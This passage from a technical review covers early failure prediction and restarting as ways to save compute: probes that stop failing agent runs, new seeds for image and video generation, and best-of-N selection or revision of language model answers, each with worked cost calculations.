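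Ruan and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a simulated household, as a stress test. With 477 runs of Qwen 2.5, the probe had an AUROC of 0.815, but the cascade saved only 10.7% of tokens at a 95% recall target. Average recall was 94.3%, and it was slightly below target at all four settings. Qwen3 succeeded in only 106 of its 477 runs, which left few successes for setting thresholds, and its cascade saved 2% to 4% of tokens. Ruan and colleagues present this as a safe way to fail, since a cascade with too little data stops almost no runs. That describes the Qwen3 result well, but the Qwen 2.5 result is less reassuring because individual splits could miss the recall target by several points.

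Ruan and colleagues measured all these savings by offline replay. They computed the activations for completed runs and counted the tokens that stopping early would have saved. They did not measure delay or monetary cost, and they did not use the saved tokens for retries. Generating the training runs also uses tokens. If a developer has to generate 800 runs first, and the cascade then saves 25% of each later run with no overhead, it takes another 3,200 runs to save as many tokens as the first 800 used.

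### Monitors that don't need activations

Ruan and colleagues also ran the cascade with their behaviour-only scorer, which uses five features, including the probabilities of the agent's own words, the length of the run and the number of error messages. At 95% recall, this version saved 9.9% for Qwen3 in WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe, and 24.8% for Qwen 2.5 in TextCraft, compared with 42.2%. Adding the five features to the probe did not improve the results. The comparison doesn't cover monitors that read the text of the run.

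Other researchers have built stopping rules from information that is easier to obtain. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, used word probabilities, output length and repetition to decide when to stop an agent running on a laptop. This cut the energy wasted on failures by 15% to 20% and lost under 5% of successes. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that stops a run when the agent predicts that it can't finish within its budget. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings look large partly because they are percentages of the tokens in failed runs only, while the cascade's percentages also count tokens in successful runs.

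Text-based monitors also work on commercial models. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict failure from an agent's last three steps. They tested the monitor on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the monitor let 99.0% of Luna's runs that would have succeeded finish, and it lowered the cost per success by 4.5%.

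With the same threshold, the monitor stopped 27.8% of Luna's would-be successes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compared with 1.0% on Verified. Its AUROC was almost the same (0.614 and 0.622). Liang and colleagues had set the threshold to stop at most 5% of would-be successes. They suggest that longer runs contributed, since each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. A threshold can therefore miss its recall target on new tasks even when the monitor ranks runs about as well as before. Ruan and colleagues likewise say that their probes and thresholds need fresh labelled data when the tasks change.

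### Cost per success

Saving tokens is only useful if it lowers the cost of what the agent achieves. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts and that a full run costs 100. Without stopping, each success costs 100/0.3, or about 333. Now add a probe that acts when a run has cost 10. It lets 90% of the successes finish and stops 60% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Number | Cost of each | Total cost |
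|---|---|---|---|
| Successes that finish | 27 | 100 | 2,700 |
| Successes stopped by mistake | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Failures stopped | 42 | 10 | 420 |
| Failures that run to the end | 28 | 100 | 2,800 |

The total is 5,950 for 27 successes, or about 220 each. If the agent can start again after every stop or failure, the probe cuts the average total per success by a third.

A probe no better than chance would stop successes and failures at the same rate. If it stopped 10% of each, 100 attempts would cost 9,100 and produce 27 successes, or about 337 per success. That is slightly worse than never stopping, because the 10 spent on each stopped run is wasted.

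Liang and colleagues give a general rule. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r the share of successes lost. The cost per success is multiplied by (1 − g + m)/(1 − r), so stopping lowers it only if g is greater than m + r. In the example, g is 0.405, r is 0.1 and m is 0.

Monitoring an agent can cost more than stopping it early saves. When Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified, the judge distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other monitor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747. Stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of running costs, but the judge's fees came to 44.9% of them, and the cost per success rose by 34.7%. Activation probes largely avoid such fees.

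### Retrying hard tasks

The figure of 220 assumes that every retry is independent and has the same 30% chance of success. This is wrong if the probe mostly flags hard tasks. The agent might have 100 tasks, 45 hard and 55 easier. If it solves a hard task one time in 15 and an easier one 49% of the time, one attempt at each gives 30 successes on average. A probe that flags every attempt at a hard task, and no others, would then stop 42 of the 70 failures and 3 of the 30 successes, the same rates as in the earlier example.

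If the agent attempts each task once, the cost per success is again 220. But retries now change the result, because every new attempt at a hard task triggers another stop. The agent spends another 10 each time and never solves the task. Without the probe, it would eventually solve all 100 tasks, at an average cost of about 787 each. The original figure of 333 also assumed equal success rates, so it is far too low for an agent that has to finish every task.

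Real coding agents behave more like this second example. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and agent software. They measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task using the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if attempts at the same task always have the same outcome. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82 for all four combinations.

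### Stopping under a fixed token budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping in a simulation where saved tokens go to further attempts. They reused the Laguna and Qwen runs from their probe tests, which cover 500 coding tasks. At each turn, a policy chooses a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The simulation deducts the run's tokens from the budget and gives the policy the run's outcome. Solved tasks leave the pool, and the score is the number of different tasks solved before the tokens run out.

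The simplest baseline is round-robin, which goes through the tasks in turn. The allocation policies choose tasks that are likely to give the most successes per token:

- A static ranking divides another model's success rate on each task by the average cost of an attempt.
- Thompson sampling also updates its estimates as it goes. It draws a plausible success rate for each task from the results so far, then picks the task with the highest rate per token. It can start with no information or with another model's results.
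- An oracle uses the model's true success rates and so gives a reference for the other policies.

With 2 million tokens on the Qwen runs, round-robin solved 53.0 tasks on average. Thompson sampling that started with another model's results solved 162.0, the static ranking 166.6 and the oracle 172.9. But on runs by a different coding model, Thompson sampling solved fewer tasks when it started with another model's results (46.1) than when it started with no information (52.5).

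Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' stopping policy used Automata, the monitor of visible behaviour that they had rebuilt, after five turns of each Laguna run. They tuned its thresholds on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Stopping alone solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and didn't beat round-robin. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling lowered the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, all within the margin of error.

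Each approach had an advantage in this comparison. The allocation policies knew each task's average token use from the full set of runs, which a new system wouldn't know. For stopped runs, only the tokens used before stopping were counted. Removing these advantages seems unlikely to make the monitor useful, since its within-task AUROC, like that of the other early monitors in the study, was only 0.50 to 0.55.

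Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replaced the monitor with artificial scores of a chosen accuracy to find out how accurate it would have to be. Combining it with allocation solved more tasks than allocation alone only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On the other coding model's runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at 2 to 10 million tokens, and began to help only at 25 million. A monitor probably adds little under a tight budget because allocation already directs tokens to tasks that the agent usually solves.

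### How both results can be right

Ruan and colleagues report large savings from stopping runs early, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues find almost no use for it, but the two studies measure different things. Ruan and colleagues count the tokens saved when each run in a fixed list either finishes or is stopped. A probe that recognises hard tasks can do well on that measure, as in the example with 45 hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count the additional tasks that the saved tokens make possible, and compare stopping with policies that already avoid hard tasks. Recognising hard tasks gives a monitor no advantage over those policies, so the monitor has to detect which attempts are failing.

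The agents also differ. Ruan and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on short text tasks, while the budget simulation used coding agents that work on whole software projects. Failures tend to be easier to predict in weaker agents, so the probes in TextCraft and WebShop may really detect failing attempts. Ruan and colleagues could check this because they have eight or four attempts at each task, but they report only pooled AUROC.

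If those probes mostly detect difficulty, stopping runs early still saves compute, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that such a monitor works as a delayed filter on tasks. Applying the same filter before the run starts could save the first few rounds as well. Comparing the cascade with a probe on the task description alone would show how much the later activations add.

### Restart or continue?

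A system that stops a run and tries again also has to do better than letting the first run continue. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this with a shared limit of 75,000 tokens for both attempts. After 20,000 tokens, they scored each run on simple features of the task and the agent's actions so far. They stopped the runs that scored below the median and gave each replacement the remaining 55,000 tokens. As a control, they stopped the same number of runs at random. The table gives the percentage of runs that led to a solution:

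| Agent software and model | Continue | Restart low-scoring runs | Restart random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |

Continuing was best in all four cases and used fewer tokens on average. A restart throws away 20,000 tokens of work, and the new attempt often runs out of tokens before it finishes. Across 224 combinations of agent, limit, threshold and stopping method, restarting was worse than continuing in 216 and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points and used more tokens.

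With Qwen3.5, stopping runs based on the monitor's scores beat random stopping by up to 1.98 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute 1.75 points of this gain to stopping more runs on hard tasks and about 0.24 to choosing the worse attempts within a task. Comparing the monitor only with random stopping would have made it look useful, even though the agent did better with no monitor.

Bulut found a similar pattern with two small models on maths problems. In all nine cases where the token budgets could be matched, continuing from the model's own partial solution beat starting again. The study didn't test activation probes, and it isn't fully independent of the budget simulation, because the two papers share an author and some data.

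### Restarting with the earlier edits

A restarted run can keep some of the stopped run's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give the new attempt access to the earlier code edits but not the earlier conversation. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore the edits. Their monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task and the last eight steps. Its training includes pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, and it does not stop any run in the first 20 steps. Both choices may help it detect failing attempts, not just hard tasks.

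Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models when set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. A rule that used only the step count saved 10% to 12%. For restarts, they used looser thresholds to catch more failures. With the threshold set to stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting with the edits raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same stops raised it only to 66.8%.

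The success of a restart from scratch also depends strongly on the task. In 500 test runs, the monitor stopped about 114 failures and 80 would-be successes. New attempts succeeded in 20.2% of the cases where the first run would have failed and 72.5% of those where it would have succeeded, so the system gained about 23 successes and lost about 22. When retries kept the earlier edits, the system recovered 28.9% of the failures and lost 8.8% of the would-be successes.

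Even after subtracting the tokens that stopping saved, restarting with the edits used 43.8% more tokens than a single ordinary run, compared with 18.2% more for restarting from scratch, partly because the system lets the stopped run finish its current edits. Some of its advantage over restarting from scratch may therefore come from the extra computation. For the other two models tested, this advantage was not statistically significant for either model on its own.

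## Restarting image and video generation from a new seed

Restarting a coding agent discards thousands of tokens of work. Restarting an image model can waste less, because the model sets the layout of a picture in its first few denoising steps. If a detector predicts at that point that a dog requested in the prompt will be missing, the system can try another seed after using only a fraction of the compute needed for a full image.

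### Why early steps reveal the outcome

During generation, the noise level falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a model's forecasts of the final image, made at different noise levels, with the image it produced. On FLUX.1-dev, a large open model, the coarsest structure of the forecast resembled that of the final image at noise levels above 0.95, while the finest detail did so only below 0.87. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place at about 0.97, and the orb in her hand appeared by 0.9.

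Duan and colleagues also split the starting noise into a coarse pattern, made of averages over 2×2 blocks, and the fine pattern left over. When they replaced only the fine pattern, the early forecasts had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 with the original ones (1 would be identical). The similarity fell to about zero when they replaced only the coarse pattern. This held for all four models they tested, so a new seed gives the model a new composition to work from.

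Correctness also depends mostly on the early steps. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that adds fresh noise at each of ten steps. They generated groups of six images, varying the noise at only one step within each group. Some images in a group matched the prompt while others didn't far more often when the noise varied in one of the first two steps than in one of steps 4 to 7. Many samplers draw noise only once, at the start, so the seed alone determines the outcome for a given prompt.

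Cross-attention maps can show a failure early too. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a child surrounded by building blocks. FLUX left out the blocks, and the attention map for the blocks was already diffuse at step 5. Attention tended to collapse onto one region when a picture had too few copies of an object, and often broke into several weak spots when it had too many. These are selected examples, so they show what a detector could use but not how reliable it would be.

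### Detecting a missing object

Betti and colleagues call their restart system HEaD+. It works as follows:

1. During the first denoising steps, a language model (GPT-3.5) lists the physical objects in the prompt.
2. At a chosen step, the system saves each object's cross-attention map and decodes a forecast of the final image.
3. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, converts the forecast and the object's name into features. A small convolutional network does the same for the attention map.
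4. A Transformer with 12 blocks combines these features and predicts whether the object will appear in the finished image.
5. If the predictor expects every object to appear, generation continues. Otherwise, the system starts again from a new seed.

To train the predictor, Betti and colleagues generated nearly 45,000 images from 4,100 prompts, with 11 seeds per prompt, and used an object detector to label the finished images. They then tested HEaD+ on 1,000 new prompts that each named five objects:

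| Generator | At least four objects, one seed | At least four, with HEaD+ | All five, one seed | All five, with HEaD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 11.68% | 19.53% | 0.88% | 1.78% |
| TokenCompose | 28.81% | 35.33% | 3.28% | 4.93% |
| PixArt-α | 42.80% | 51.65% | 8.80% | 12.72% |

The paper's main quality results are gains of 7.85 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6.52 for TokenCompose, a model fine-tuned for prompts with several objects. These are gains in images that contain at least four of five requested objects, although the paper describes them as gains on four-object prompts. The predictor was trained on Stable Diffusion 2 images and needed no retraining for these generators.

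The table compares HEaD+ with a single ordinary image, which takes less computation. The check came halfway through generation, and the system could try up to five seeds. On the Stable Diffusion models, a prompt that fails the check five times uses at least 150 denoising steps, enough for three ordinary images. Betti and colleagues don't report how often three ordinary images would have included a good one. Another remedy, *Attend-and-Excite*, corrects attention during sampling and produced at least four objects in 28.01% of images on the same test.

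Restarts may also leave other errors in place. In a test that required two objects in a particular arrangement, such as one above the other, HEaD+ raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images containing both objects from 39.6% to 60.2%. The share that also had the right arrangement rose only from 19.2% to 20.0%. It reached 33.8% when Betti and colleagues added a second predictor that estimates where each object will be and triggers a restart if the predicted arrangement is wrong.

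### How much time restarts save

Betti and colleagues estimate that HEaD+ reduces the time needed to get a complete image by up to 32%, although their detailed results show a saving as high as 37.7% with a check at step 5 of 50. A check at step 25, the setting that produced the quality gains, saved only 14.2%. All of these savings come from a simulation that tries seeds until one produces a complete image.

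Stable Diffusion 2 gets all the objects right in 30.61% of images with four requested objects, so without early checks it needs 1/0.3061, or about 3.3, attempts on average to produce a correct image. At step 5, the predictor correctly passes 90.2% of objects that will appear and catches 50.2% of those that won't. An image that will contain all four objects has to pass four checks, which happens with probability 0.902^4, or about 66%. The simulated system therefore discards about a third of its good images, but it still saves time because an attempt stopped at step 5 takes only a tenth as long as a full image.

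The simulation overestimates the saving by treating every incomplete image as if all four objects were missing. The predictor then has four chances to catch a missing object, so it catches an incomplete image with probability 1 − 0.498^4, or about 94%. If only one object is missing, the probability is about 63%, even counting false alarms about the other three. The simulation also underestimates the saving, because it counts a full image's steps for each good image that the system stops early. If every incomplete image lacked exactly one object and only the steps actually run were counted for stopped images, the saving at step 5 would be about 23%.

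False alarms can also eliminate the time saved. With an earlier version of the predictor, which correctly passed 88% of the objects that would appear, checking at step 25 made the process 11.7% slower than not checking.

### Prompts that no seed solves

The simulation also gives every attempt the same chance of success, regardless of the prompt. Betti and colleagues' own data show that this is wrong. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced complete images for 26.96% of attempts at four-object prompts. If every attempt had that chance independently, the share of prompts with at least one success in 11 seeds would be:

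1 − (1 − 0.2696)^11 ≈ 0.97

Of the prompts, 79.87% succeeded with at least one of the 11 seeds. About a fifth failed with all 11, compared with the 3% expected if every prompt had the same chance of success, so some prompts must be much harder than others. For example, the data would fit if a fifth of prompts never succeed and the rest succeed about a third of the time.

Trying new seeds can help with most prompts. Although a single attempt succeeds only 27% of the time, nearly 80% of prompts have at least one working seed among 11. But a system that retries until it succeeds could use most of its compute on the hardest prompts, just as an agent can on a task it never solves. HEaD+ avoids this by limiting the number of restarts and then finishing the seed with the most predicted objects.

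### Predicting a quality score from attention

HEaD+ detects only particular errors. Cui and colleagues' Diffusion Probe instead predicts an overall quality score from the cross-attention maps, without decoding a forecast. The probe is a small convolutional network whose inputs are the current step number and the maps from ten blocks of the image model. Cui and colleagues trained it on images from 15,000 captions, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the score that ImageReward, a model of human preferences, gave each finished image.

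They tested the probe on images from 5,000 other captions. For the AUROC, they counted images with a score above the median as good and the rest as bad. Each image took 25 steps:

| Probe reads the maps at | SDXL | FLUX | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Step 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Step 10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Step 15 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement comes by step 5, so Cui and colleagues chose that step for picking seeds. Their system runs ten seeds for five steps each, keeps the one with the highest predicted score and finishes only that one. This takes 10 × 5 + 20 = 70 steps, compared with 25 for one image and 250 for ten. The measured times are consistent with these counts, at 42.62 seconds with the probe, 14.70 for one image and 147.00 for ten. Using the probe is thus 3.45 times as fast as finishing all ten images, but takes 2.9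 times as long as making one.

The quality gains over a random seed were larger on SDXL than on FLUX. On SDXL, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.71 to 0.82, and the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt, rose from 28.31 to 30.14. On FLUX, ImageReward rose only from 1.02 to 1.06 and the CLIP score from 31.37 to 31.41, even though the probe's AUROC was slightly higher there.

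One explanation is that the AUROC is pooled across prompts, so it may partly measure which prompts FLUX handles badly. Cui and colleagues do not report how well the probe ranks images of the same prompt. They also selected test images to cover a wide range of quality, which makes good and bad images easier to separate.

The 70 steps are also nearly enough to finish three images, which ImageReward could score directly. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the best of three images is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. A probe that picks from ten therefore needs a correlation of about 0.55 with the final score, among images for the same prompt, to do as well as finishing three images and keeping the best.

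Changing the prompt worked better on FLUX than changing the seed. When Cui and colleagues used the probe to choose among four rewritten versions of a prompt, ImageReward rose to 1.10 and the CLIP score to 32.85, and each image took 28.29 seconds. But on SDXL, the same procedure raised ImageReward only to 0.72, compared with 0.82 from choosing a seed.

### Probing the denoiser's activations

A probe on the denoiser's activations seems to do better. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained such probes for Stable Diffusion 2, two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. For each model, they generated 500,000 images from 100,000 captions. Their system, Probe-Select, runs five seeds for the first 20% of the steps and finishes the one with the best predicted score. This takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 times as much compute as finishing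 all five, or 1.8 times as much as making one image.

At the 20% mark, the rank correlation between predicted and final ImageReward scores was 0.99 for all four models. Choosing one of five seeds on FLUX.1-dev raised the average ImageReward score from 0.92 to 1.79 and the CLIP score from 30.92 to 33.04. These are far larger gains than Diffusion Probe achieved on FLUX with twice as many seeds.

Guo and colleagues' other results suggest a smaller effect. In a separate test on 1,000 captions, also with FLUX.1-dev and a check at 20%, the chosen image averaged about 1.36 when the probe picked from ten seeds and 1.45 when it picked from 100, so picking from only five seems unlikely to reach 1.79. Even the lower figures are a large improvement on the average of 0.95 without selection, and they score the chosen image, which is what a user of seed selection cares about.

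The correlation of 0.99 is less informative because it also covers images generated from different prompts. It fell to 0.66 without the part of the training that rewards the probe for matching its features to the prompt. That part may help the probe judge whether an image fits its prompt, or it may only help the probe recognise difficult prompts.

### Judging a decoded preview

Both probes need access to the inside of the image model. A simpler approach is to decode a forecast of the final image early on and score this preview with an ordinary image scorer. Guo and colleagues tried this at the 20% mark with BLIP-ITM, a model that checks whether an image matches a text. Its scores for the previews correlated at only about 0.52 with its scores for the finished images, compared with 0.98 for the probe. They concluded that early assessment needs a dedicated probe, because previews are blurry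 and standard scorers were trained on finished images.

Fan and colleagues found that a different judge can read the previews much better. Their system, Keystone, turns the prompt into specific questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas or whether the cup is left of the plate. A general-purpose vision model answers each question with a probability, and the lowest probability becomes the image's score. The model needs no training on previews. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they tested how often each judge ranked a correct image above an incorrect one for the same prompt, using previews from step 8 of 40:

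| Judge | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| VQAScore | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

These figures amount to a within-prompt AUROC, which the probe studies don't report. ImageReward is close to chance on three of the four kinds of prompt, which supports Guo and colleagues' finding about standard scorers. But Keystone's results on counting and position show that the previews already contain much of the information needed to judge the final image. Colours are harder to judge even in finished images, where Keystone reached only 0.68.

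One of Keystone's search methods finishes the first image in the usual 40 steps if its preview scores above a threshold. Otherwise it runs more seeds to step 8 and finishes the best one. With eight seeds in total, this takes 8 × 8 + 32 = 96 steps, compared with 320 for finishing all eight. On a benchmark of prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, Keystone's searches were more accurate than finishing eight images and choosing with any of the other scorers, and they used less than half the generator compute. That figure excludes the vision model's compute, which Fan and colleagues report separately.

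Other methods improve the preview or train a scorer for noisy images. In *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews*, Jia, Liu and Wang (2026) trained small corrections that let a model produce a rough but faithful version of the final image in three or four steps. A person or any image scorer can then choose among these drafts. In their comparison, the drafts led to better choices overall than the probe-based predictors. *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents NoisyCLIP, which scores the noisy latent directly. It chose among six seeds using 150 steps instead of 300, and matched or outperformed standard CLIP at the same or higher compute.

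Fan and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a probe on activations or attention maps, so it is unclear whether a probe could outperform a good judge of previews. A probe may still need less compute. Diffusion Probe takes 0.05 seconds per prediction, while Keystone calls a large vision model for every preview.

### Intervening in video generation

Restarting early could save even more time in video, where a single attempt takes minutes. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, built a system that decodes previews and uses an existing video-text model, ViCLIP, to score how well they match the prompt. The normal decoder for CogVideoX-5B takes about four seconds per preview, almost as long as a denoising step, so they replaced it with a tiny converter that produces a rougher preview in 0.02 seconds. The system usually decides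 around step 11 of 50.

When a video scores too low, the system generates a single frame from the prompt before trying again. If that frame matches the prompt clearly better than the video does, the system blends the frame into the early steps of the new attempt. Otherwise, a vision-language model compares the failed preview with the prompt and rewrites the prompt, and the system restarts the video. On CogVideoX-5B, the system flagged 384 of 946 videos and rewrote the prompt for 293 of them. After the rewrite, 168 still scored too low, and the system tried the single-frame method on those.

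Kwon and colleagues measured quality with VBench, a set of 16 automatic tests, and compared several alternatives. Extra time is relative to making one ordinary video:

| Method | CogVideoX-5B: score | Extra time | Wan2.1-1.3B: score | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary video | 0.778 | 0% | 0.789 | 0% |
| Best of three seeds, chosen by ViCLIP | 0.787 | 200% | 0.796 | 200% |
| Rewrite every prompt first | 0.787 | 3.9% | 0.815 | 11.7% |
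| Finish the video, then redo failures | 0.793 | 43.7% | 0.815 | 51.3% |
| Early intervention | 0.800 | 16.6% | 0.805 | 20.3% |
| Rewrite first, then early intervention | 0.813 | 18.7% | 0.820 | 25.1% |

On CogVideoX-5B, early intervention gave better results than redoing finished failures and took much less extra time. On Wan2.1-1.3B, it also took less extra time but gave a lower score. On the larger Wan2.1-14B, it raised the score from 0.812 to 0.819 and took an estimated 8.2% more time.

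Much of the benefit seems to come from better prompts. Choosing among three seeds with the same scorer helped less than early intervention on both models and used about ten times as much extra compute. On Wan2.1-1.3B, rewriting every prompt in advance worked better than early intervention and used less compute. Combining the two worked best, so detecting failures still helped. But rewriting can have side effects that the preview score doesn't capture. On Wan2.1-1.3B, the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 54% to 40% with early intervention, and to 32% with rewritten prompts alone.

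The main test used one video per prompt, so it can't show whether the detector identifies unlucky seeds or only difficult prompts. This matters less when the system responds to a detection by rewriting the prompt, because a better prompt can help with either problem.

Kwon and colleagues' system also shows that early intervention can be useful without reading activations or attention maps. The system needs access to the unfinished latent and control over denoising, so it wouldn't work with a commercial service that returns only finished videos.

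## Choosing, retrying or withholding a language model's answer

A system can generate several answers from a language model and keep the best one, much as it can try several seeds in an image model. The gain is easier to calculate for text because many answers are either right or wrong.

### The best of two answers

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p, and that the system generates two independent answers and keeps the one with the lower error score. There are three cases:

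- Both answers are right, with probability p², so either choice is correct.
- Only one is right, with probability 2p(1 − p). The system keeps it if the probe ranks the pair correctly, which happens with probability A, the within-task AUROC.
- Both are wrong, and the choice makes no difference.

Adding the first two cases gives:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

This is p(1 − p)(2A − 1) more than the accuracy of a single answer. If p is 0.6, a probe with A = 0.55 raises accuracy from 60% to 62.4%, one with A = 0.95 raises it to 81.6%, and a perfect probe raises it to 84%. A developer who puts a pooled AUROC of 0.95 into the formula will expect a gain of nearly 22 points, but will get 2.4 if the within-task AUROC is 0.55.

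Across many problems, the total gain from selection also depends on how the model's successes are distributed. If a model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, its accuracy is still 60%, but selection cannot help because p(1 − p) is zero for every problem.

### Choosing among twelve answers

Yuan and colleagues sampled up to 12 solutions to each maths problem and kept the one with the lowest probe score. They compared this with picking at random, taking the most common final answer (majority vote), and a perfect choice that succeeds whenever any of the solutions is right. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

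| Model (parameters) and number of solutions | Random | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), 3 | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), 8 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), 12 | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), 3 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), 8 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), 12 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

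Picking a solution at random should work equally well with 3 solutions or 12, so the variation in its score on the smaller model, from 56% to 60%, is noise. Most of the probe's gains are no larger than this 4-point range.

The best-of-two formula explains why the gains are so small. On the smaller model, the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 when solutions are pooled across problems, but the gap between right and wrong solutions to the same problem corresponds to an A of only about 0.65. Success rates also vary widely between problems. If every problem had a success rate of 60%, at least one of three solutions would be right 94% of the time, compared with the actual 73%.

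These figures also limit the possible gain from selection. A perfect choice from three solutions improves on a single one by p(1 − p)(2 − p). This improvement averaged 14 points. Since 2 − p is between 1 and 2, the average of p(1 − p) is between 0.07 and 0.14. With A = 0.65, choosing between two solutions would therefore gain only about 2 to 4 points. Yuan and colleagues found no gain from this on either model, though their test could easily have missed an effect that small.

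Majority voting works better than choosing by probe score because it uses agreement between solutions, which the probe ignores when it scores each one separately. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually be the most common among 12 solutions, even though most are wrong. Voting fails when the model tends to repeat one mistake. It also needs short answers that can be compared directly, so it is harder to use for essays or code.

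A system can combine scores with voting. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, repeatedly draw a random subset of the candidate answers, record the highest-scoring answer in each, and return the answer that wins most often. This method outperformed ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 setups. They used separate reward models to score the answers, but it should also work with an error probe, whose scores are similarly imperfect.

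Other researchers have built probes for selection. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) starts from a linear classifier that averages activations over a whole solution and distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy. But this figure, like a pooled AUROC, combines results from different problems. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* selects single steps instead of whole solutions. It samples several versions of the next step and continues from the one its probe scores highest. This could stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest of a solution if the probe can tell good steps from bad ones within the same problem.

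### Revising an answer or drawing a new one

A system can also use the probe to decide when the model should try again. In Yuan and colleagues' self-correction test, the model had to review its solution and fix any errors. Reviewing every solution lowered accuracy by three points. Even when a perfect trigger limited reviews to wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just one point, from 60% to 61% on the smaller model and from 70% to 71% on the larger one.

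Even with a perfect trigger, the review fixed only one of the roughly 40 wrong solutions in every 100 from the smaller model, so better error detection would not have made this method work. Yuan and colleagues argue that the model revises with the same flawed computation that produced the error. The prompt may also have contributed, since the model was told to correct any errors it found but not that there was one.

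A fresh sample would probably have done much better. Suppose that a probe flags a share t of the wrong answers to a problem and a share f of the right ones, and that the system replaces each flagged answer with a new one. A replaced wrong answer becomes right with probability p, and a replaced right answer becomes wrong with probability 1 − p. The new accuracy is:

p + (1 − p)t × p − pf × (1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)(t − f)

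With a perfect trigger, t is 1 and f is 0, so the gain is p(1 − p). On the smaller model, this gain averages between 7 and 14 points, compared with one point for revision. A perfect trigger with up to two replacements would match a perfect choice from three solutions, which solved 73% of problems on the smaller model and 84% on the larger one.

A real probe would help less, and one that detects only whether a problem is hard would not help at all, because t and f would be equal for each problem.

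Revision can fail even when the model receives detailed feedback. When Qwen3-4B's first program failed its tests, Di Cicco gave the model its code, the error output and an instruction to fix the failure. The first repair succeeded on only 14 of 266 tasks, and three more rounds brought the total to 20. Many of these tasks may have been too hard for the model, and Di Cicco didn't test whether it could solve them by writing new programs from scratch.

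### Stopping a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and often keep checking an answer that is already right. A probe can stop the reasoning at that point. Unlike selection, this is meant to save tokens while keeping accuracy the same.

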